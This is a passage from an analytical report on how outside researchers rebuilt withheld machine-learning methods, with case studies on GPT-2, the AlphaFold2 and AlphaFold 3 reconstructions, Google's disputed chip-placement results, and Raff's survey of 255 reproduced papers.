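People kept rebuilding GPT-2 as an exercise after November 2019, when they no longer needed to, and their results show how quickly computing costs become less of a barrier. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000 (32 TPUs for a week at $8 an hour each). In July 2024 he reproduced the full-sized model in 24 hours for $672, on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of his post, attributes the lower cost to better hardware, software and data, and notes that his evaluations were not comprehensive.

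In October 2025 his next project took 12 hours on a similar machine, or just under $300, to slightly outperform GPT-2, according to Willison's *nanochat*. By January 2026 it took three hours and $73 to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. In March the record was 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same hourly rate, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects.

Between 2019 and January 2026, the cost of matching GPT-2's score fell 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the cost of GPT-3's final training run had fallen at the same rate, it would have dropped from $12 million to about $50,000 by 2026, the value of the computing the Brown students used in 2019. This is only an extrapolation, and GPT-2's cost may have fallen unusually fast because hobbyists compete to reach its publicly known score.

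When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated actors could replicate language models without its help.

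The nine months without observed abuse do not show that withholding the model prevented any. For the last two or three of those months, anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version or the Brown students' model, and OpenAI still saw no sign of abuse. The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 was not yet much use to spammers. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay by Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement. Clark compared the decision to withhold GPT-2 to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

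## AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3: rebuilding protein predictors without their code

On 1 December 2020, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a half-hour conference talk on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and had just beaten every other method by a wide margin. DeepMind promised a paper but gave no date. Six and a half months later, a university laboratory published its own model, RoseTTAFold, built partly from what the talk had revealed. RoseTTAFold did not match AlphaFold2, but it was better than any other tool available to scientists outside DeepMind. In May 2024, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 with pseudocode but no code, and within four months the developer of a rebuilt version reported comparable accuracy.

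DeepMind disclosed two related methods, AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3, in very different amounts of detail, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the extra detail helped outsiders rebuild them. Neither case is mainly about misuse. AlphaFold2's method just hadn't been published when outsiders began to copy it, and DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code largely to protect a drug-discovery business.

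### Protein structure prediction and CASP14

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take years, so biologists try to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Every two years they test their methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers send out sequences whose structures experimenters have recently solved or are still solving, but have not released. Entrants have three weeks to return their predictions.

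The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of the four percentages of the chain's central carbon atoms, one per amino acid, that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% of these atoms within those distances would score 82.

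AlphaFold2's median score at CASP14 in 2020 was 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* places in the range of experimental structures. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second, and Anishchenko, Baek and colleagues (2020) reported that its best entry averaged 66.9.

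CASP also gives rebuilders an unusually good published benchmark. Once the contest ends and the structures are public, anyone can run a new model on the same proteins and compare its results with the winner's. The main danger is that test answers leak into the training data, as happened to Leahy with GPT-2.

### What the talk revealed

*AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the slides for the talk, described the system from input to output. The slides named the databases that AlphaFold2 searches for related proteins and the public collection of structures that DeepMind trained it on. A diagram showed how information flowed through the network. The slides also named the standard physics software that tidied up the final structure, and listed the proteins where the team had intervened by hand. DeepMind's written summary in CASP's book of abstracts added some of the team's reasoning,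 such as its finding that existing networks gave too much weight to amino acids that are close together along the chain.

DeepMind left out the code, the weights, the number of layers, the training settings and the exact operations inside the boxes of the diagram. It reported the result and its measured quality, and outlined the method. It also named its data, all of which was public, so unlike the students who copied GPT-2, people rebuilding the system did not have to guess at the dataset.

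To follow the outline, it helps to know that predictors learn a great deal from a protein's relatives. Researchers line up the sequences of similar proteins from many species in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably in contact when the protein folds. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, the paper on RoseTTAFold, listed five advances that they took from the talk:

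1. AlphaFold2 starts from the alignment itself. Earlier methods started from statistics that researchers had computed from it.
2. It uses attention, in which the network learns which positions should exchange information, however far apart they are in the chain. Earlier networks used convolution, which mostly combines information from neighbours.
3. It has two tracks, one for the sequences and one for a map of the distances between amino acids, and passes information back and forth between them.
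4. It refines the positions of the atoms with an SE(3)-equivariant transformer. This is a network that treats a molecule in the same way wherever it sits and whichever way it is turned, so it does not have to learn each orientation separately.
5. It learns end to end, which means that errors in the final 3D structure adjust the weights in every part of the network.

### Building RoseTTAFold

The Baker laboratory learned from the five advances which components to use, but not how to connect them. Baek and colleagues therefore tried many ways of passing information between parts of the network. They compared twelve versions, ten of which appear below.

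Contact accuracy in the table is the share of a model's most confident contact predictions that are correct, counting only contacts between parts of the chain that are far apart in the sequence. Structure accuracy measures, from 0 to 1, how well the distances between nearby atoms match the true structure. The laboratory reported structure accuracy only for versions that produce 3D coordinates.

| Version | Contact accuracy | Structure accuracy |
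|---|---|---|
| One track, precomputed statistics, convolution | 54% | – |
| One track, raw alignment, attention | 58% | – |
| Two tracks, first way of feeding distances back to the sequences | 54% | – |
| Two tracks, second way of feeding them back | 58% | – |
| The same with two further changes | 62% | – |
| The same, enlarged | 67% | – |
| The same, with a 3D module at the end | 67% | 0.70 |
| Three tracks, 3D structure updated before the other tracks exchange information | 64% | 0.68 |
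| Three tracks, 3D structure updated afterwards | 69% | 0.72 |
| The same, with a 3D module at the end | 69% | 0.77 |

The laboratory considered feeding distances back to the sequences to be AlphaFold2's most distinctive feature. Its first two-track version did this with cross-attention, a standard technique from machine translation, and was no better than the starting point and worse than a single track with attention. In the next version, the distance map directly determined which positions in the sequences exchanged information, and accuracy rose by four percentage points.

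Someone who had thought of the two-track design independently might well have dropped it after the first attempt. That would have been a small example of the mistake described earlier, discarding the right approach after trying it. Baek and colleagues knew that a two-track network had just won CASP14, so they had good reason to suspect their implementation rather than the design, and to keep trying.

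The third track was the laboratory's own idea. As DeepMind presented it, AlphaFold2 worked out the 3D coordinates only after it had finished processing the sequences and distances. Baek and colleagues thought it might help to keep a provisional 3D structure throughout and let all three kinds of information influence one another. This helped only when the network updated the structure after the other tracks had exchanged information, which gave a contact accuracy of 69%. When the network updated the structure earlier, accuracy was 64%, lower than that of the two-track version.

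Enlarging the two-track network added five points, as much as any design change in the table. This depended more on computer memory than on new ideas. The laboratory had too little memory to train the three-track model on large proteins whole, so it used pieces of at most 260 amino acids.

The final model had 130 million weights and took about four weeks to train on eight Nvidia V100 chips. That is roughly 5,400 chip-hours, or about $16,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The earlier experiments cost extra, and Microsoft donated some of the computing. Even so, cost was a far smaller barrier than for GPT-3.

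### How close RoseTTAFold came

On the CASP14 proteins, the two-track model did considerably better than the laboratory's own contest entries, which had been the best after AlphaFold2. The three-track model did better still, but AlphaFold2 outperformed both. The comparison was not blind, because the proteins' structures were known by then, but the laboratory had trained only on structures released by February 2020, before the contest began.

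RoseTTAFold was also tested blind by CAMEO, a project that continually sends prediction servers the sequences of newly solved proteins. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold outperformed every other server in the test, which did not include AlphaFold2, on 69 proteins of medium or high difficulty.

Baek and colleagues could not say for certain why they fell short. In the June preprint, they suggested that their hardware had limited the size of the model, or that DeepMind had used more computing for each prediction. DeepMind had reported running several chips for days on a single protein. For a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming chip, after an hour and a half of searching for related sequences. By the time the paper appeared in *Science*, Baek and colleagues had added the possibility that DeepMind had used a better architecture or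 a better loss function (the measure of error minimized in training). They did not run the experiments that would separate these explanations, so the gap may reflect withheld detail, a lack of hardware or both.

The laboratory posted its preprint on 15 June 2021, six and a half months after the talk. Its server was already running in the CAMEO test by 15 May, so the model worked within five and a half months. On 15 July, *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper, *Nature* published DeepMind's, and DeepMind released its code. Nobody in the public record had rebuilt AlphaFold2 to comparable quality before DeepMind disclosed the method, so the delay was longer than seven and a half months. It is impossible to say how much longer, because the disclosure ended the need for a reconstruction.

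The difference in quality did not matter for many purposes. Crystallographers, who work out structures from the way crystals scatter X-rays, often need a good predicted model to interpret their data. Baek and colleagues used RoseTTAFold's predictions to solve four datasets that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Predictions from their previous method, trRosetta, had failed on all four. According to GeekWire, RoseTTAFold could also predict how proteins fit together in complexes, while DeepMind had run AlphaFold2 only on single proteins.

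When a dangerous method is withheld, a rebuilder who wants to do harm only needs to reach the level at which the method becomes useful, which may be well below the published score. One capable rebuilder can also supply the method to everyone else. The laboratory released its code and weights and opened a free server. Within a month, people had submitted more than 4,500 proteins to the server, according to the Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker directs.

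### How much came from the talk

Baker credited DeepMind, telling *Science* that "our work is really based on their advances," as GeekWire reports. The five advances appear throughout the design, and the laboratory probably made more progress in the six months after the talk than it would have without it.

But this was probably the academic group best placed to use the talk. It had come second at CASP14 and already had trRosetta and its training data. trRosetta predicts the distances and angles between amino acids, then folds the chain to fit them. The group also had software for building full structures from such predictions, and a separate network for estimating how accurate they were. Much of the rest came from other groups' published work, including the SE(3)-equivariant layers, the memory-saving forms of attention and the technique for extracting paired mutations from an alignment.

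The laboratory was also improving quickly before it heard the talk. At CASP14 it had entered a server left unchanged since CASP12, four years earlier. Anishchenko and colleagues report that this server scored 44.7 on average, compared with 66.9 for the laboratory's best new entry. At that rate the laboratory might have reached RoseTTAFold's accuracy on its own within a few years, although progress in such contests is uneven.

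*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports 145 other entries at CASP14. Their teams could all learn the same things from DeepMind's presentation, but until July 2021 the best model that other scientists could use came from the runner-up. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publication most helps people who can apply an insight but would not quite have reached it alone. A group with no experience of protein prediction would have learned little from the talk beyond a list of components.

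Knowing that AlphaFold2 worked was also less decisive than Wiener's argument would suggest. DeepMind had proved that such accuracy was attainable with its resources, but Baek and colleagues wrote that this left open whether anyone outside a leading AI company could achieve it. RoseTTAFold then showed that a university laboratory with eight chips could approach that accuracy.

### AlphaFold 3: pseudocode and a web server

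DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) extended prediction from proteins to their complexes with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper included pseudocode, but the companies withheld the code and weights.

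Scientists could use the model through a free website. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* describes the restrictions: ten predictions a day at first and later twenty, no commercial use, and a fixed list of small molecules. Because of the fixed list, nobody outside could check how well the model handled a new drug, which was one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's main claims.

The companies and the journal gave different reasons for withholding the code. According to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind said the website balanced researchers' access against the company's commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs. According to GEN, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal weighs several factors, including biosecurity, when deciding whether to require code, and may accept pseudocode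 instead.

Biosecurity was probably not DeepMind's main reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. In DeepMind's own assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published the same day as the AlphaFold 3 paper, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) reported that they had consulted more than 50 experts. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 "can be safely released" and added no material risk beyond existing prediction tools. Their assessment accompanied a website on which DeepMind could screen requests, so it does not directly show that they thought the weights were safe to publish. But about a week later DeepMind promised to give academics the weights within six months, which it is unlikely to have done if it had thought them dangerous.

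The promise followed a protest by scientists including Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. GEN reports that Dunbrack told the journal it would be a mistake to publish without code, and that the editors did not show Dunbrack the revised paper. Dunbrack and nine colleagues then wrote a letter to the journal. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported on the letter on 14 May. More than 650 scientists had endorsed it by 16 May, and more than 1,000 by the end of the month.

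*AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, the letter by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, predicted that turning the pseudocode into working code that came close to AlphaFold 3's performance would "require months of effort". It also questioned whether anyone could fully validate such a reconstruction while access to the original was so limited.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

Several groups immediately started rebuilding AlphaFold 3. By June 2024, Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University was working from the pseudocode. Callaway (2024) reported on the researchers trying to produce fully accessible versions in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*

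The Chinese technology company Baidu released HelixFold3, the first of the main reconstructions, at the end of August 2024, just under four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Baidu reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's for proteins, DNA, RNA and common small molecules, and released the code for academic research.

Chai Discovery, an American start-up, then released Chai-1 on 9 September. The model largely follows AlphaFold 3's design, with some additions. Chai Discovery tested it on PoseBusters, a public benchmark that measures how often a model places a small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in a protein. Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time, about the same as AlphaFold 3's published 76%. Because AlphaFold 3's score was public, rebuilders could compare their results with it without access to the original model, which partly addressed the letter's concern about validation.

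DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024, according to *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source*. "Open source" is an overstatement, because the licence forbids commercial use and DeepMind gives the weights only to academics who ask for them. Within a week, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 for anyone to use, including companies. They reported that it was on a par with the leading models.

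ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described Protenix, its reconstruction of AlphaFold 3, in a technical report in January 2025. Its developers had to settle some ambiguous steps in AlphaFold 3's published description and correct typographical errors in it, even though the description included detailed pseudocode. A copy of the code would have made this work unnecessary.

AlQuraishi's group and its partners took longer, releasing a preview of their version, OpenFold3, in October 2025, more than 17 months after the paper. The preview did not match AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* presented it as progress towards a fully open model. The group had less reason to hurry once DeepMind had released its code, so working from pseudocode accounts for only part of the 17 months. In early 2026 ByteDance released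 a newer version of Protenix and reported that it outperformed AlphaFold 3 at a similar model size and with training data from the same period.

### A talk compared with pseudocode

| | AlphaFold2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders had | A half-hour talk, its slides and a short written summary | A full paper with pseudocode, and a restricted website |
| First main reconstruction | RoseTTAFold, after six and a half months | HelixFold3, after just under four months |
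| Reported quality | Clearly below the original | Comparable to the original for common molecules |
| Original code released | After seven and a half months | After six months, with restrictions |

The rebuilders who had pseudocode worked faster and got closer to the original. The pseudocode must have helped, since AlphaFold 3's pseudocode specified how information should pass between parts of the network and in what order. The Baker laboratory had spent many experiments on those questions.

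But the rebuilders of 2024 had other advantages. DeepMind had published AlphaFold2's code in 2021, except for the training code, and AlQuraishi and colleagues had written their own training code and published it as OpenFold. AlphaFold 3 builds on the same design as AlphaFold2. A 2026 review, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, describes the new network's main block as a simplified replacement for the old one. Rebuilders could therefore start from the existing programs and add the new parts. There were also more of them, and they had more money. They included Baidu and ByteDance, which are among China's largest technology companies, whereas the Baker laboratory had trained its model on eight chips.

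However, AlphaFold 3 was harder to copy than AlphaFold2 because it handles many more kinds of molecule. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the time saved was due to the pseudocode. Studies that compare many papers give a better idea of its effect.

The protesters' estimate of "months of effort" was about right for a company with plenty of engineers and chips. Withholding the code gave DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs about four months before a rival reported comparable results, but it did less to protect their commercial position after that. The terms of DeepMind's release still exclude drug companies, but those companies could use Boltz-1 for free from November 2024, little more than six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper.

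## Google's chip-placement method: a published result outsiders struggled to reproduce

In June 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could lay out a section of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who took months. A university group rebuilt the missing parts of the method and found that it often did worse than a technique from the 1980s. Google replied that the group had not run the method properly. Failed reconstructions are common in machine learning, so the GPT-2 and AlphaFold cases alone would overstate what outsiders can rebuild.

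Google was protecting confidential chip designs, not trying to prevent misuse. It released code seven months after the paper, once it had checked export rules and removed links to its internal software.

### The task and the method

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a computing unit. Each block in Google's tests contained up to a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memory, and millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Designers have to arrange the macros and cells so that the wires are short, signals arrive on time and no area becomes too crowded. Existing software handled the standard cells well, so Google concentrated on the macros.

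Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated the job as a game. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time, largest first. A simpler program then positions the standard cells in clusters, pulling connected clusters together and pushing overlapping ones apart. Only at that point does the network receive a score:

score = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

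Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and density measures how crowded the components are. The researchers choose the weights λ and γ. All three quantities are quick estimates, because commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a placement and the network needs tens of thousands of examples. The network learns by trying placements and receiving a score, a method called reinforcement learning.

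The network first trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPUs, a stage known as pre-training. It then trained for up to six hours on each new block. On five TPU blocks new to the network, Mirhoseini and colleagues reported placements that were better than or comparable to those of human engineers on all the main measures. They also reported that the network beat RePlAce, a leading academic program, and simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one, though less often as it runs. Simulated annealing produced 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than the network, although it ran for three times as long.

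The paper described the network in detail and listed its hyperparameters, but offered the code only "upon reasonable request". Google also withheld the five TPU blocks, so outsiders could not check a rebuilt chip placer against the published results the way they could run a rebuilt AlphaFold on the CASP proteins and compare scores. The paper used one public processor design, Ariane, but only to study the training, not to compare the method with human engineers or RePlAce.

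### The San Diego reconstruction

Google released a version of the code, called Circuit Training, in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, set out to test it at the University of California, San Diego. According to slides by Cheng and colleagues, the dataset and some of the code were still missing. Google had released two important parts only in compiled form, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. One places the standard cells and the other calculates the score. The group worked out what both did and wrote open versions, while Google engineers answered questions. It also wrote its own simulated annealing program because Google had not released one.

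Google's released code differed from the paper, so anyone who followed the paper would have built something different. The paper weighted congestion and density at 0.01 each in the score. The code set congestion to 0.5 and density to 1.0, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both. The network described in the paper received information about indirect connections between components, but the code included only direct ones. The code also needed a rough starting position for every component, which the paper had not mentioned.

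Cheng and colleagues tested three open designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, which have 133, 220 and 324 macros. They laid out each design for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes. The table gives the total wire length in metres for the 45-nanometre versions (shorter is better).

| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code, without pre-training | 4.9 | 36.8 | 123.3 |
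| Human experts | 4.7 | 25.9 | 107.6 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.0 | 30.9 | 125.7 |
| RePlAce | 4.6 | 33.0 | Did not run |
| Commercial placer from Cadence | 4.1 | 23.1 | 102.9 |

Google's code trained for 32 to 81 hours on these designs, while the commercial placer took between three minutes and two hours. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than Google's code in five of the six versions and a better score in four. Google's code did better on one measure of signal timing in four of the six, and it narrowly beat RePlAce overall, as claimed in *Nature*. Simulated annealing got a better score than Google's code on all 17 public circuits from 2004, and RePlAce did better still.

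### Markov's critique

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), chip-design researcher Igor Markov argued that the problem went beyond one failed attempt to reproduce the method. He pointed out that the six-hour figure left out the 48 hours of pre-training. Google's paper gave results for only five blocks, without the number or sizes of their macros, and did not describe the qualifications or effort of the engineers its method had beaten. Markov also thought Google had handicapped the competing methods. For example, it ran RePlAce on clusters of standard cells, though RePlAce's designers had built it to place millions of individual cells.

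The critique drew on *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished manuscript by a second team at Google and outside co-authors. This team had access to 20 TPU blocks and did pre-train the network, but still reported that a better version of simulated annealing beat it. Google refused to let the team publish. A third Google group, which also had access to the withheld material and prepared the code for release, reached the opposite conclusion. It reported replicating the *Nature* results twice, once with the original code and once with its own.

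Markov also cited allegations of fraud that a former Google employee made in a lawsuit. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) deny any misconduct and quote a court document in which a Google investigator wrote that the employee suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence.

Both sides have interests at stake. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues, who were defending their own paper, object that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and disclosed neither. They also say that an internal committee found that the experiments in *Stronger Baselines* did not support its claims, and that they gave the committee scripts with which their method beat the improved simulated annealing.

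### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues said the San Diego group had tested a weakened version of the method. Their most serious complaint was that the group had not pre-trained the network. A network pre-trained on other chips has already learned useful placement patterns, such as leaving room in the middle for standard cells, while an untrained one has to learn them from scratch on every chip. On Ariane, the untrained network needed 48 hours to approach the results the pre-trained one could produce in six.

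Cheng and colleagues answered that they could not have repeated the pre-training, because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the pre-training code. Google had also written on its code page that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's. Goldie and colleagues replied that pre-training just means running the method on several examples, which the code had always allowed. That describes the procedure correctly, but anyone rebuilding the method would still have needed 20 suitable chip blocks, and few modern designs are public.

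The San Diego group also used less computing power, with 26 programs trying out placements and collecting scores, compared with 512 for the *Nature* paper, and eight graphics chips instead of 16. The network gets only one score for each complete placement, so it needs a great many attempts, and running fewer programs produces fewer attempts per hour. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also criticises the method for learning inefficiently. Although fewer graphics chips can mean smaller batches, which make each update to the weights noisier, the group kept Google's batch size of 1,024. It also allowed about 36 hours for training, compared with Google's 14, because its machines were 2.6 times slower.

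Goldie and colleagues also complained that the group had stopped training too soon. If a network is still improving when training stops, its final score understates what the method can do. They judged that none of the group's four published training curves had levelled off.

Another objection was that weights suited to Google's own chips may penalise the wrong thing on a 45-nanometre test chip. Google designs chips for processes below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested even when components are less tightly packed, and its engineers had advised the group to adjust the weights. Finally, Goldie and colleagues warned that rewriting the compiled parts could have introduced errors, since a small mistake in calculating the score would train the network towards the wrong goal.

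Goldie and colleagues also disputed two of Cheng and colleagues' other findings. Cheng and colleagues had reported that the starting positions shortened the wiring by 7 to 10%, which suggested that the method was getting help from commercial software. They tested this by starting with every component at a single point. Goldie and colleagues said that this broke a preparatory step that sorts standard cells into clusters, and that skipping the step did no harm on a TPU block. Cheng and colleagues had also found that the score barely predicted the quality of the finished chip, so a network could improve its score without producing better chips. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test covered one old design and only its better-scoring placements, and that rough training goals often work well.

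The two sides disagreed about how much Google had helped. Cheng and colleagues say Google engineers twice confirmed that they were running the code correctly. Goldie and colleagues say the engineers confirmed only that the code could train from scratch on one simple example, and had warned the group about the shortage of computing power.

Goldie and colleagues cite the method's use in Google's products as evidence that it works. Engineers adopted 10 of its layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. The researchers also report that the method beat two commercial programs on most of 20 TPU blocks in a blind comparison in 2020, though licence terms prevented them from publishing a direct comparison. This is good evidence that Google found the method useful on its own chips, but outsiders can't use it to judge how well the method compares with a carefully tuned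 rival on anyone else's chips.

### *Nature*'s review and a second attempt

In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper warning readers that the journal was investigating the performance claims. Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written to accompany the paper. Goldie and colleagues say that the journal carried out a second peer review and decided in April 2024 that "little" needed correcting. In September 2024 *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind announced the addendum, named the method AlphaChip and released the weights of a pre-trained model.

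Markov was not satisfied, because the addendum's new results came from one more confidential block and Google had not released the pre-trained model's training data. Outsiders therefore could not rule out that the model had been trained on the chips used to test it. Goldie and colleagues called this concern speculation. Communications of the ACM, the magazine that published Markov's article, asked Google for benchmark results and did not receive any.

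The released weights made a fairer test possible. Cheng and colleagues tried again in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They started from Google's pre-trained model, did some pre-training of their own, ran 256 collectors and doubled the length of training. They also converted Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane into a format standard design software could use, and made enlarged copies of it. Simulated annealing and human experts still outperformed AlphaChip, and simulated annealing used much less computing.

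Some results supported Google. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, the network failed to learn from scratch but succeeded after pre-training. Google's model, pre-trained on 20 varied TPU blocks, eventually did better than the group's own model, which was pre-trained on pieces of the same design. So pre-training mattered, as did the data that Google withheld, but simulated annealing still beat both models on that chip. In the new tests, the starting positions no longer gave the benefit that the group had reported in 2023.

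As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by anyone else. The evidence now suggests that AlphaChip has no general advantage over well-tuned simulated annealing, although it may have one on Google's own blocks.

### Missing details or an overstated result

A reconstruction can fall short because the rebuilders lacked something, because the original result was weaker than reported, or both. In 2023 the San Diego group could not tell how much each contributed, because any shortfall might have come from the missing pre-training data. Making that explanation less likely took the release of the weights and nearly three more years.

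A made-up example shows how withholding details makes a failed reproduction less informative. Suppose a reader thinks a published result is equally likely to be sound or overstated. With all the code and data, a capable team would fail to reproduce a sound result 10% of the time and an overstated one 90% of the time. If the team fails, the chance that the result is sound drops from 50% to 10%. Now suppose the authors withhold important details, so the team would fail 60% of the time with a sound result and 95% of the time with an overstated one. After a failure, the chance that the result is sound is still 39%, not much below the initial 50%.

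Withholding hampered Google's critics, but it also kept Goldie and colleagues from checking the 2023 results. The 12-nanometre designs were proprietary, and Goldie and colleagues say the San Diego group did not share the processed 45-nanometre files despite more than ten requests.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to judge whether withholding a dangerous method has worked. If nobody rebuilds it for five years, the missing details may have stopped them, or the method may never have worked as well as reported, in which case the five years should not be counted as a delay. Someone who tries to rebuild the method for malicious use and fails can't tell which explanation is right either, and may give up on a method that works or waste years on one that doesn't.

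## Reproducibility studies: which missing details stop replication

Some researchers have tried to reproduce many papers and compared the results to learn which missing details matter most. One researcher, working alone and without looking at the authors' code, reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers. A Norwegian team at least partly reproduced six of the seven AI papers for which it had code and data, but only five of the 15 for which it had data alone. Carelessness or lack of space, not fear of misuse, probably explains most of the omissions, so the results apply only partly to deliberate withholding.

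### Raff's 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) covers 255 attempts by Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, to reproduce machine-learning papers. Raff made the attempts between 2012 and 2017, many of them for a software library, on papers dating back to 1984. A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, though for very large speed-ups, matching the order of magnitude was enough. By this standard, 63.5% of the attempts succeeded.

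Raff then recorded 26 features of each paper, such as the number of equations and whether it looked intimidating, and found that ten were associated with successful reproduction. The table shows five of those ten, along with code release, which was not associated with success.

| Feature | Category | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to implement it | One | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
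| | Four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters | Specified | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| | Partly specified | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| | Not specified | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Pseudocode | Almost as detailed as code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| | Fairly complete | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| | Terse list of steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| | None | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| Computing needed | Desktop computer | 135 of 213 (63%) |
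| | Consumer graphics chip | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| | Server | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| | Cluster of computers | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Authors' response to email | Replied | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| | Did not reply | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| Authors' code | Released | 92 of 136 (68%) |
| | Not released | 70 of 119 (59%) |

If releasing code made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would appear about one time in five (p = 0.213). For each of the other five features, the corresponding probability is below one in a thousand.

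Readability had the strongest link with success, but Raff measured it by counting how many readings it took to complete an implementation. Readers have to keep returning to a paper when a step is missing, so the count partly measures missing detail rather than the quality of the prose. It is also partly circular, since a paper that is hard to implement will get more readings.

Hyperparameters are easier to interpret because an author either includes them or leaves them out. Raff reproduced 72% of the papers that specified them and 38% of those that did not. Among the failures, Raff recalled implementations that seemed faithful to the paper but lacked some "minor" detail that made a big difference. Other papers skipped a step, described one ambiguously, or left readers to derive difficult formulas. Raff rarely suspected that the results were false, unlike some of AlphaChip's critics.

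Papers with no pseudocode were reproduced more often than papers with a terse list of steps. Raff's explanation is that papers without pseudocode often explained the method well in words, while readers of the terse lists had to keep turning to other parts of the paper. An outline of the steps may therefore reveal less about a method than it appears to.

Papers with more tables were also easier to reproduce, but papers with more graphs were not. Raff suspects this is because a table gives exact numbers to aim for. That would fit other cases in which a published result served as a target, though careful papers may simply include more tables.

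Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster, despite having access to one. That may reflect the limits of working alone more than the difficulty of reproducing such papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, point out that others reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and BERT, a Google language model, within months of their release, although both needed a lot of computing.

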